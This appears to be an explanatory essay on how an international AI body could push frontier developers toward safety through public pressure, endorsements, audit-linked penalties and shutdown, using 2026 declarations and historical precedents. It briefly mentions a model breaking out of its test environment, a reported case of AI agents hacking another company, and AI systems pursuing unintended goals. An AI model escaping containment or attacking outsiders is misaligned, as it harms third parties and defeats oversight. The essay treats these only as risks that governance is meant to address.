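# How an international AI body could enforce safety practices: public pressure, endorsements, audits with penalties, and shutdown

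## What could an international AI body be, and what would it enforce?

An international AI body is any organisation that works across borders to make the development of artificial intelligence safer. It might be a private nonprofit with a few dozen researchers, or an agency that governments set up by treaty. Either would deal mainly with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. As of early December 2026, no global body has power over these companies, though the European Commission gained enforcement powers within the European Union in August. Claims about what a global body could achieve therefore rest on its design, or on analogies with nuclear power, finance, aviation and pollution control, where supervisors have a longer record.

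### Safety practices and the four levers

Such a body would have to judge companies by their safety practices, because a judgement based on whose model caused a disaster would be accurate but too late to prevent it. Safety practices here include five things. Dangerous-capability testing checks, before release, whether a model can help someone break into a power company's network or grow a pathogen. Safeguards are the measures that keep users from getting such help, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring. A company also has to secure its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can run the model and remove its safeguards. Incident reporting means telling authorities and other developers when something has gone wrong. Finally, a company needs rules, set in advance, for which test results would make it withhold a release or halt training.

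The body has four instruments, or levers, for changing what a company does about any of this:

- Soft pressure consists of statements, ratings and private criticism that carry no legal consequence. The body might publish a finding that a named company released a model before it had finished testing for help with biological weapons.
- An endorsement is a public finding that a company meets the body's standard. The company can show it to recruits, customers, insurers or suppliers. A hospital group, say, might buy only from endorsed developers.
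- An audit-linked penalty starts from an audit, in which outsiders examine whether a company meets a stated standard and see evidence that the public cannot. A fine or the loss of a right follows if the company fails the audit, refuses it or deceives the auditors. Suppose the auditors ask for the record of who has copied the model weights and the company withholds it: the refusal alone would cost it money.
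- A shutdown is a compulsory stop to a model's release, its use, a training run or a whole data centre. An order to halt a training run after the model has broken out of its test environment would be one case.

Anyone can criticise or endorse a company, but only a state, or a body to which states have given authority, can fine it or shut down its computers. A nonprofit can recommend a fine or a shutdown, but a government with the power to impose it has to agree.

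### Why a company that cares about safety may still do too little

Enforcement is necessary only if companies do less for safety than the rest of the world would want. There is an ordinary economic reason to think they do, even if no one involved is callous.

Suppose a company has a model ready for release and could spend three more months testing it. (All the figures here are invented.) The delay would cost the company $500 million in profit. Of that, $400 million would go to rivals who pick up the customers, and nobody would get the other $100 million. The tests would cut the chance of an accident that does $20 billion of damage from 5% to 1%, which avoids $800 million of expected harm (4% of $20 billion). For the world as a whole, the delay avoids far more harm than the $100 million it costs, if one ignores what the waiting customers lose. But if the company would bear only a quarter of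 the damage itself, through lawsuits and lost business, the tests are worth $200 million to it and cost it $500 million, so it releases the model without them.

The gap exists partly because accidents also harm people outside the company, and partly because a delay helps its rivals. In a very large accident, the company bears an even smaller share of the harm, because it cannot lose more than it owns.

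If the directors also care about strangers, they will count the whole $800 million of expected harm, which would be enough to make them wait if their rivals' conduct didn't matter. But if customers move to a less careful rival, and this raises the chance of an equally bad accident there by three percentage points, the delay adds $600 million of expected harm. It then prevents only $200 million on balance, and a company that also counts its own lost profit will release after all. A careful company can reach this conclusion in good faith, but it can also reach it too easily, because it is convenient to believe that the others would be worse.

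In the same example, if an international body required every rival to run the same tests, no company would gain $400 million from another's delay. The company would weigh a cost of $100 million against a private benefit of $200 million and would test willingly, without any fine. But it would need to be confident that its rivals were really testing, so checking is nearly as important as punishing.

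Some events of 2026 fit this picture. OpenAI disclosed over the summer that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, so an outsider bore some of the harm from OpenAI's work. In September, the heads of some of the biggest AI companies argued that development should slow, as the Canadian Press reported in Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Their statements are consistent with being willing to slow down only if their rivals did, but also with wanting good publicity.

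It is unclear how strong the pressure to race is. A company loses little by coming second if it expects the winner to use its lead much as the company itself would have. Some of the hurry may also come from habit and rivalry more than from calculated advantage. If these factors weaken the pressure, mild measures would achieve more than the arithmetic implies.

### Magma and the IAIA

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, worked through what a careful company and an international body might do as transformative AI approached. By transformative AI he meant AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He called the exercise a nearcast because it asked how the critical events would go if they happened in a world otherwise much like the present one. His imagined company, "Magma", has good reason to think it can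 build transformative AI within a year. It also has a lead of six months to two years, during which there is little chance that anyone else will deploy a comparable system.

Magma has to weigh two dangers. If it trains and deploys a very powerful system, the system may pursue goals that nobody intended, with catastrophic results, which Karnofsky calls action risk. If Magma holds back, someone less careful may train and deploy one later, which he calls inaction risk. The company in the example above faces the same dilemma, but for Magma human survival is at stake instead of $20 billion.

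He pairs the company Magma with a hypothetical International AI Agency (IAIA), whose name echoes that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The IAIA tracks every major AI project in the world. Ideally, it knows how close each one is to a dangerous system and what its developers are doing about alignment, which means making a system do what its developers intend. It presses companies to protect their weights. It also collects safety findings from companies such as Magma and shares them selectively, because a finding about how to control a powerful system may also help a reckless developer build one.

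The four levers come more or less directly from Karnofsky's account of how the IAIA might get companies to take sufficient precautions. He lists "soft" pressure through discussions and statements, and endorsements that help a company recruit talent or obtain resources. He imagines, for example, that large suppliers of computing power might serve endorsed companies first. The IAIA could also recommend, or in some versions order, penalties or even closure for a company that does not comply with audits or take proper safety measures. He also wants the IAIA to look for bargains between companies. For example, two rivals might give each other access to chip features that reveal how much computing each is doing. This would reduce the pressure to race, because neither company would have to take the other's restraint on trust.

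Karnofsky leaves the IAIA's legal form open, from private nonprofit to treaty-backed agency, and for most of the scenario it doesn't depend on formal powers. It relies mainly on informal legitimacy. It has attracted the best experts, its recommendations are well argued, and governments commonly see them as something to follow by default. In an intermediate form, a legislature could authorise its government in advance to act on a formal IAIA recommendation, so the IAIA could trigger a fast response without having any power of its own. Karnofsky prefers to leave the IAIA discretion over when to act, and he reserves drastic measures for when a catastrophe looks imminent.

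The legal form matters most for monitoring. A nonprofit IAIA would see only what companies agreed to show it. Magma would probably let it watch the safety tests, because Magma gains from a credible witness. A reckless competitor could decline, or could accept and then end the arrangement when the results turned bad. The IAIA would learn something from a refusal, but not the reason for it. It would therefore see most clearly into the companies that least need watching. An IAIA with legal backing could demand the test results, and a company that hid them would be breaking the law. But the law would bind only in states that had adopted it and were willing to apply it, so a developer in a country outside the treaty could still refuse. Karnofsky notes that monitoring could face major political, logistical and technical difficulties in either version, and he doesn't try to solve them.

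The scenario is useful for showing what jobs such a body might do, but it isn't evidence that the body would do them well. Karnofsky assumes that Magma and the IAIA both act well and trust each other, which he concedes is a rosy setup. He also assumes that the IAIA already has its standing, which is the hard part. A body earns deference by being right about what is happening inside companies, and without legal powers it can learn this only if companies let it look. It would have to start with willing companies and build a record from there.

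### The call by Finland and Norway

Governments came closest to proposing something like an IAIA on 21 September 2026, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement. Press accounts differ on the number of supporters. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 as of that day: 21 leaders and ministers from 20 states (including both Finland's president and its prime minister), and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The states include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain or France, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out.

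The signatories ask companies for transparent safety protocols, "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks. The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies, and the signatories do not say who would impose the requirement. They ask governments and regional organisations for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. Their boldest request is for members of the United Nations to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". This institution would be able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that governments agree in advance should prompt talks.

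This institution would have the groundwork for all four levers but no power to enforce any of them itself. Endorsements and audits both need a standard to measure companies against, and penalties tied to audits also need verification. A meeting of states could lead to a shutdown if those states chose to order one under their own laws. But the call doesn't give the institution any power to punish, and it doesn't set the thresholds. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea, according to Hindustan Times, but governments would still have to negotiate all the details.

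### Canada's technology stability board

Canada, which had signed the call, was also promoting its own design. In mid-September 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney suggested an AI safety board similar to the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. His minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, discussed the "technology stability board" with his counterparts in the G7 group of large economies on 22 September. Solomon said it would evaluate models before release to make sure they are "aligned" with what they are supposed to do. Narcity reported that nobody had yet launched or announced such an institution.

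The position was roughly the same on 3 December. Solomon told reporters in Ottawa that Canada wanted to "set something up very quickly", but he did not answer directly when they asked whether the board was confirmed or still theoretical. "We're working with our allies," he said (Global News, 2026).

The proposed board does not exist, so it has no power to punish. The body it is modelled on gives little reason to expect such a power, since it makes recommendations and leaves the decision to whoever receives them. The Canadian idea also combines two somewhat different jobs: watching a whole system for signs of trouble, and testing individual companies' unreleased products. Testing is much more intrusive, and the board could do it only if developers handed over their models or governments made them. Solomon has not explained what would happen to a model that failed. If the board simply published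 its finding, it would be applying soft pressure backed by unusually good information, which may be quite valuable. To keep the model off the market, governments would have to write the board into their laws.

### The Paris declaration

The declaration that President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris on 9 November 2026 goes further in one respect, because companies signed it alongside governments. Every version of the list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

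The versions differ on the rest. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) listed nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It listed nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The three extra states may have joined overnight, since the declaration was open to new endorsements, or the Dutch government may have listed them because they took part. A French presidency statement, relayed in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), includes all three among those attending. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in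 transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version add "verification" to that list.

The developers' promises are more specific than anything in the call by Finland and Norway. The developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will support evaluation by qualified independent experts, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, so a reluctant company could dispute how much evaluation it must support. They will also build a fail-safe way to switch off any model operations "within their control", including training runs and use inside the company.

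In that last promise, the companies committed only to having a way to shut their systems down. They decide when to use it, and no outsider gains a right to order its use, so this is not the shutdown meant by the fourth lever. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* overstated the promise by describing it as a commitment to shut systems down when things go awry. The promise is also limited to what is "within their control", and a company that has published a model's weights cannot switch off the copies on other people's machines.

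The signatory governments commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could one day give a monitoring body information that companies would rather withhold. They also recognise a need for laws on who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, though this falls well short of legislating. Such laws would raise the share of the harm that a developer bears itself, which is a quarter in the invented example. As for a new institution, they see value only in exploring whether "a cooperation mechanism would help".

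The declaration is not binding and contains no penalties. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power, and noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the content but argued in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* that voluntary promises have failed before and will fail again unless a regulator follows them up. He is probably right that the text alone won't make signatories comply. It does support soft pressure, because critics can now cite the sentence that a signatory breaks if it turns away every independent evaluator.

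The signatories provide one route to harder enforcement by committing to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Any fine or compulsory stop would therefore have to come from a national regulator acting under national law. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Because enforcement would depend on national regulators, these absences are more serious than missing signatures on a statement of principle usually are.

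## Can statements and ratings change what AI companies do?

An international AI body could start using soft pressure, such as public statements and ratings, straight away. But a statement affects an AI company only through how other people react to it. The body must find something out about the company and publish a judgement. People the company depends on must notice the judgement, believe it and care. The company must then expect them to do something that harms it, such as cancelling a contract or voting for a stricter law. Even then, the company may argue, wait, or change only what outsiders can see.

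In the invented example of the company deciding whether to test its model for three more months, testing cost the company $500 million and spared it $200 million of expected damage. Criticism would therefore change the decision only if the company expected to lose more than $300 million from it. Suppose a critical finding had a one in ten chance of driving away customers worth $1 billion in profit. The expected loss would be $100 million, so the company would release the model anyway. A smaller expected loss would be enough if the body's ratings led rivals to test too.

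The effect of a statement or rating also depends on who hears it. Customers mostly care what a model does for them. A hospital would drop a chatbot that gave its patients bad advice, but it has less reason to drop one because a stranger might use it to grow a pathogen. Investors would lose money in a disaster, but they also profit from an early release. Employees may care more than customers or investors do, and they are hard to replace. Legislators can do a company the most harm, if they hear about the finding and have the votes to act on it. Almost all of these people have to judge from documents, since they can't watch what the company does.

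### The World Bank's ranking of countries

Some of the best measurements of this process come from ratings of governments. From 2006 the World Bank, which lends to developing countries, ranked nearly every country by how easy it was to do business there, using measures such as the number of procedures and days needed to start a company. The ranking gave the bank no power to change laws, but *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) examined whether governments changed them in response.

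Many governments tried to climb the World Bank's ranking. Vladimir Putin wanted Russia to go from 120th place in 2011 to 20th in 2018. An Indonesian minister said his ministry had made a regulation in response to the bank's survey. By 2015 more than 50 countries had committees that used the bank's indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014 these countries made 2.7 relevant reforms a year, against 1.2 elsewhere, and they rose 11 places on average while the others fell 13. They also gained about one place per reform, nearly twice as much as the others, which suggests that they were choosing reforms for their effect on the score. This doesn't prove that the ranking caused the reforms, because a government that already wanted to deregulate would also be more likely to set up a committee, and Doshi and colleagues didn't know when the committees began.

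Their before-and-after comparison is a harder test. They checked whether four measures of the burden of starting a business (procedures, days, cost and minimum capital) fell faster in 134 countries once the full ranking appeared. All four did, but the burden had already been falling for years. When they allowed for a steady trend, only procedures and cost still showed a break in 2006. The breaks were small, about 2% and 5%, and the statistical evidence for them was fairly weak. The bank had phased the ranking in, publishing data from 2002 and lists of the best and worst countries in 2005, so a sharp break would have been surprising even if publicity worked well.

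They also ran an experiment on one of the audiences, asking 150 investment professionals in the United States how likely they would be, on a scale from 1 to 7, to recommend investing in an unnamed emerging economy. Everyone saw the same figures for growth, inflation, unemployment and income. One group saw nothing else, a second was also told that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, and a third was told that it ranked 130th. People who saw the rank of 130 scored the country about a point lower than people who saw no rank. The rank of 30 raised the score by only 0.15 points, which could easily be chance. When the researchers adjusted for the investors' backgrounds and their guesses about where the country was, the drop from the rank of 130 shrank to 0.6 points, with weaker statistical support.

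If investors in AI companies react the same way, a body's criticism would influence them more than its praise. But that is very uncertain, because the investors who reacted this way were risking no money and had only five facts to go on.

The ranking mostly scored laws as written, so a government could improve its rank by amending a law that its officials continued to ignore. Doshi and colleagues report that other researchers compared the scores with surveys of firms and found them largely unrelated to what happened in practice. Some firms in badly ranked countries got construction permits faster than firms in well-ranked ones.

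Because the World Bank's Doing Business ranking mattered so much, it was also tempting to manipulate. In January 2018 the bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, told the Wall Street Journal that the bank had manipulated the ranking to hurt Chile's socialist government, and then retracted the claim. In *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, Sandefur and Wadhwa wrote that Romer's theory probably wasn't credible, but they also considered the ranking itself not credible.

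The bank scrapped the ranking in September 2021 after manipulation of other countries' data came to light. The law firm WilmerHale, which the bank had hired to investigate, reported that year that staff had altered China's data in the 2018 edition, lifting it from 85th place to 78th. They did so under pressure from the bank's leadership, while the bank was seeking its members' support for more capital. The bank had also found irregularities in the 2020 data for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. An international AI body would face the same temptation to alter embarrassing grades if it depended on the governments it graded for its budget, or on the companies it graded for access to their models.

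### Naming and shaming governments

Criticism can also improve one kind of behaviour while another gets worse. *Sticks and Stones*, a 2008 paper by the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton, examined how governments behaved after outsiders publicly condemned their human rights abuses, using data on 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. For each country and year, she counted how many of three sources had criticised it: Amnesty International, two Western news magazines, and the UN Commission on Human Rights. She then compared that count with the government's behaviour a year later, allowing for its earlier abuses, wealth, population, wars, treaties and type of regime.

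After being criticized, governments tended to improve political rights, for example by holding elections or passing laws that let more parties compete. This improvement was too small to distinguish from chance in the main comparison, but it was clearer three years after the criticism. Governments did not generally stop killing and torturing people. Torture and disappearances were slightly more common after criticism. Each additional source of criticism was associated with a rise of 0.047 points for torture and 0.029 for disappearances, on scales from 0 to 2. Democracies did not respond any better than other regimes.

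Hafner-Burton offers two explanations. Some leaders could rewrite an election law but couldn't control their police or local militias. Others made a visible concession and then undermined it, for example by holding the election foreigners demanded and having voters beaten. She cautions that criticism may not have increased the violence, since governments may attract criticism when things are already getting worse, and they might have used even more violence if nobody had been watching.

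An AI company could respond to criticism in a similarly lopsided way. If critics attack a developer for having no written safety framework, it can write one in a few weeks. It could also make up that time by shortening its tests, and outsiders might never know. We can't infer from data about dictators how often companies do this, but a body that graded only frameworks would make it attractive.

Later work on human rights is somewhat more hopeful but inconclusive. According to openDemocracy's *Shaming and blaming*, criticism by human rights organisations can change states' behaviour if the right partners and conditions are present. Snyder (2019) thinks the evidence for a strategy built on shaming is tenuous, and he disagrees with Kelley and Simmons, two of the researchers behind the World Bank study, about the benefits of rating states on their rights record.

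Who is criticising also seems to matter. UChicago News explained that governments have more effect when they criticise allies than adversaries, where criticism often backfires, but that they criticise allies less because it puts the relationship at risk. A body run by Western governments might therefore find it easiest to condemn Chinese developers, who would have the least reason to listen.

### INPO and its private grades

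The most encouraging precedent operated almost entirely out of public view. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private nonprofit that inspects their plants. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, they gave it authority over themselves because they recognised that any one utility's conduct affected all of them. Another meltdown at any plant could have turned the country against all nuclear reactors.

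The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described how its inspections worked around 2010. A team of about 20 people inspected each of the 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry, but not from the utility under inspection. Each inspection took five to six weeks, including two at the plant. The team watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, training and whether managers corrected known faults.

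INPO gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president showed everyone's grades to the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private meeting. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or a 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the grade at the meeting. A 5 triggered a shutdown, but INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. It kept the grades from the public, but notified the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, when it found serious problems at a plant.

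This arrangement fixes several of the weaknesses. INPO knows what happens inside the plants because its staff have been there. The audience is small, expert and hard to fool, and everyone in it would suffer from a colleague's accident. Plant managers can also admit faults without the press reporting them. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reported that the industry's collective insurer takes the grades into account, so they affect companies financially. It also reported that, in its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to close plants, or delay opening them, until they had fixed particular safety problems.

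Over the period, American reactors went from running about 60% of the time to more than 90%, and Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits private peer review rather than penalties or public embarrassment. That probably gives peer review too much credit, because running time is only a rough sign of safety, utilities earn more when their reactors run, and the NRC supervised the same plants throughout. Every utility belonged to INPO, so there are no American plants outside it to use for comparison.

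Peer pressure has done less in the chemical industry, which launched a programme called Responsible Care after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India. The programme protected members' share prices when another company had an accident, but it didn't make the members perform any better, according to research described in Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*. The National Commission views the programme more favourably, and says executives from leading firms pressed laggards to comply. Andrew King, one of the researchers behind the Tuck findings, worries that regulators trust such schemes more than they should. Regulators could easily place too much trust in an AI industry club too.

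### Peach Bottom

INPO's pressure on Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, failed at first but apparently worked two years later. Three Mile Island Alert, a watchdog group critical of the industry, compiled a chronology of what went wrong at the plant, largely from newspapers and trade reports.

In December 1985 INPO found that the company's performance was still declining and listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff conduct. In January 1986 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chairman, Lee Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low". He predicted that nothing would improve until Everett personally acknowledged the need for change. Everett kept his job, and the plant continued to operate.

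On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down the Peach Bottom plant, according to the company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988). Operators had been sleeping on duty, playing video games and fighting with rubber bands and paper balls. During the shutdown, the company had to spend an extra $5 million a month on replacement electricity. In September the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, gave the company's executives what a spokesman called his strongest "tongue-lashing" yet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987), and told them not to expect a restart soon. But when INPO visited in October, it found little sign that the company had held its managers to account.

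Pate wrote again on 11 January 1988, this time to a committee of the company's board. He dismissed a reorganisation plan, saying it left mostly the same ineffective managers in charge, and INPO asked for the letter to be made public. The company's president, John Austin, resigned on 3 February, and Everett retired in April. Three Mile Island Alert attributes both departures to INPO's criticism. The NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million in August and allowed the plant to restart in April 1989. A company spokesman estimated that the shutdown had cost the company about $300 million by then.

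The same man sent much the same message to the same company in both letters. In 1986, he wrote privately to the chairman while the plant was running, and little happened. In 1988, he wrote to the directors, and the letter soon became public. By then the company was losing millions every month and needed the regulator's permission to reopen the plant. Any of these changes might explain the different results, but the company would have had much less reason to satisfy INPO if the NRC had not already closed the plant.

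An AI version of INPO could probably recruit good inspectors, but it would have more trouble reproducing the other conditions. American utilities mostly served separate regions at the time, so they could share safety lessons without helping a competitor, while AI developers compete for the same customers. In most countries, an AI body would also have no equivalent of the NRC to back it up.

### The record in AI

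The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the AI industry's closest equivalent to the World Bank's ranking. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes the index twice a year and hopes it will create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". For the summer 2026 edition, a panel of experts graded nine companies in six areas. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4, a C+. OpenAI followed with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, both a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

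eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that these scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use. For the previous edition, in December 2025, the reviewers worked from public material and a survey that five of the eight companies answered, as Fortune (2025) reported. With evidence like that, they could see whether a company had a policy on protecting model weights, but not whether its staff followed it.

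It is hard to credit any change in companies' conduct to the index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the two editions, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta may have been trying to improve its grade, or it may have published more for other reasons. Yet the reviewers also said that the top four companies, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Because a ranking compares companies with one another, the leaders can retreat together without any of them losing its place. The letter grades could show a joint retreat, but the top company could still truthfully tell recruits that it came first.

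Companies have written more safety documents. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Public expectation probably helped, but some jurisdictions were also starting to turn parts of these frameworks into law, which gave companies another reason to write them.

The order of events is clearer in a smaller case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model in March 2025 without a safety report, although it and other developers had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about their models' capabilities and risks. About three weeks later, after critical press coverage, Google published a short model card, a summary of the model's abilities and tests. Google said it had tested the model before releasing it and that the release was only experimental. The campaign group PauseAI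 protested outside Google DeepMind's London office at the end of June, and dozens of British parliamentarians signed an open letter of complaint in August.

The press coverage may have sped up the model card, but the protest and the letter came too late to have produced it and could only have affected later releases. Google did publish a model card and a separate report on dangerous capabilities at around the time it launched Gemini 3 Pro that November. By then it had also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so the change can't be credited entirely to the campaigners. The change was also only in when Google published a document. Google says it had done the testing all along, and if that is false, a model card published on time wouldn't necessarily reveal it.

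Anthropic, by contrast, dropped a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety rules, to pause development if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' dangers. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change made Karnofsky's concern about inaction risk part of company policy. Anthropic instead offered published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

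Again, the change was to a document. Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise if doing so had cost billions of dollars, so they can't say how much safety was lost when the company removed it. But the promise gave critics something definite to hold the company to, and removing it did only modest damage to Anthropic's reputation. The company still came first in the index five months later. An international AI body should expect other companies to notice. If it criticises companies harshly for breaking promises but only mildly for not making them, they would be prudent to promise less. The body would do better to judge every company against a standard that the company did not write.

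In the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Donald Trump that each would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

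Google and Meta signed it, but six weeks later they did not join the Paris declaration, which was also voluntary. They may have preferred the terms of the one they signed. But they also have more to fear from the American government, which buys their products and can regulate them, than from a conference in France. An international body might influence them more by persuading that government to repeat its findings than by publicizing the findings more widely itself.

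Anyone will be able to check whether the six companies have appointed their auditors and formed their committees, but it will be much harder to tell whether a committee ever delays a release the company wanted to make. An outside evaluator working inside the company might notice. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both promised that September to admit such evaluators.

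## What is an official endorsement worth, above all in hiring?

Unlike criticism, which threatens a company with a loss, an endorsement offers it a gain. Karnofsky's first example of such a gain was help in recruiting talent, and AI companies do seem vulnerable in hiring. Few people can do frontier research, partly because they learn it on training runs that only a handful of companies can afford. Even a company with enough money to buy more chips may be unable to find another person who knows why its last training run failed.

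Pay reflects this. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had reason to make his staff look coveted and loyal, so the figure deserves some suspicion, but Meta was certainly offering a lot of money. If some of these researchers would turn down money to work for a company they considered careful, an international AI body with no legal power could still give that company something valuable by endorsing it.

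Nobody has run an experiment on whether they would. The nearest ones involve people who earn much less.

### Experiments on ordinary workers

*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports experiments on two websites where people find short jobs. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, Burbano posed as a company hiring people to interpret an image, which takes about a minute. While they waited, some workers read about the company's gifts to charity and others didn't. Each worker then marked which payments, from nothing to 30 cents, they would accept. Burbano drew the actual payment at random afterwards, so workers couldn't gain by exaggerating how much pay they required.

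The 434 workers asked for 15.8 cents on average if they had not read the message about charity and 14.0 cents, or 11% less, if they had, though the statistical support for this difference is weak. The best workers, those with perfect approval ratings from past employers, reacted much more strongly. They wanted about 7 cents more than the others without the message, but gave up about 6 of those cents if they had read it.

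For the second experiment, Burbano worked with a real start-up that advertised data-entry jobs on Elance, a site for freelancers. Of the 79 people who bid, those who had read that the start-up wanted to do good for the community and the environment asked for $73 on average, while the others asked for $131. A few very high bids account for part of this gap, which shrinks to $33 after excluding the top and bottom 2% of bids and adjusting for differences between the applicants. The message about doing good also mentioned excellent customer service, so social responsibility may not explain the whole gap.

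Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, went further and founded a company. They advertised data-entry work in 12 American cities and sent details to 1,103 people who asked for them. The details offered either $11 or $15 an hour. About half the emails also contained four sentences explaining that the company served some charities at cost. The share of people who then applied was:

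| | $11 an hour | $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of charities | 30.1% | 40.8% |
| Four sentences about charities | 38.2% | 49.4% |

The four sentences raised applications by about 24%, and the extra $4 raised them by about 32%, so a paragraph that cost little had about three quarters of the effect of a large pay rise. The paper reports that the paragraph's effect was between 8.0 and 8.7 percentage points, which is far too precise for groups of this size. An ordinary calculation gives a range of roughly 3.5 to 13 points. The effect is probably real, but it could be anywhere from half to one and a half times the reported size.

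The researchers hired 170 people for ten days to record what they saw in street photographs. On alternate days, the workers read on their screens that the client was a charity paying only the cost of the work. The researchers estimate that on those days the same people spent 24% less time on each photograph and idled 42% less between photographs, with almost no loss of accuracy. People who had applied after reading about the charities were also faster and slightly more accurate to begin with, though they worked about 20 minutes less per day.

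Later work supports this, with one exception. *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good* (Burbano, 2019) found that a message about charitable giving made online workers more willing to do extra work, especially those already inclined to help others. But Hedblom and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by List and Momeni, *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, in which such messages led some employees to misbehave at work. Perhaps those employees felt that their employer's good deeds excused some misconduct of their own.

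### From data entry to frontier research

None of these employers had an endorsement. They described themselves, and in the second of Burbano's experiments a start-up got much lower bids by announcing good intentions that nobody had checked. So the experiments measure what it's worth to look responsible, but not what an independent finding adds to a company's own advertising. Every frontier developer already advertises its commitment to safety. Researchers may be cynical enough to ignore these claims and trust only an outside body, or they may be as easily satisfied as the freelancers, in which case an endorsement would add little.

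Some of this effect would probably disappear when hiring AI researchers. Among the workers who had read about the company's charity, those who told Burbano they took it as a sign that the company would treat its workers well had asked for almost 4 cents less than the rest. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense on a website where workers might worry about getting paid. A researcher with a contract and a lawyer doesn't have that worry, and can't learn much about how an employer treats its staff from its tests of whether a model will help with pathogens.

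There are also reasons to expect a stronger effect. A well-paid AI researcher would miss a tenth of their pay less than a poor worker would. Researchers might also help cause a disaster themselves, so they have more reason than a data-entry clerk to care how their company behaves. The best workers on Mechanical Turk were the most responsive, which is somewhat encouraging, but the second experiment didn't clearly repeat this, and being good at one-minute picture tasks is very different from being good at training models.

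Even if researchers would accept less pay to work for an endorsed company, the savings would be small by a frontier developer's standards. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers on $1 million each, and an endorsement lets it pay them 2% less. It saves $20 million a year. In the invented example of the three months of tests, the company needed another $300 million in benefits to justify running them, so $20 million wouldn't change its decision. But if losing a good team would set the company back two months, keeping the team is worth about $330 million at that example's cost of delay, which is enough to justify the tests. The endorsement would have to make the difference between the team staying and leaving, which is unlikely.

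### What people at AI companies have done

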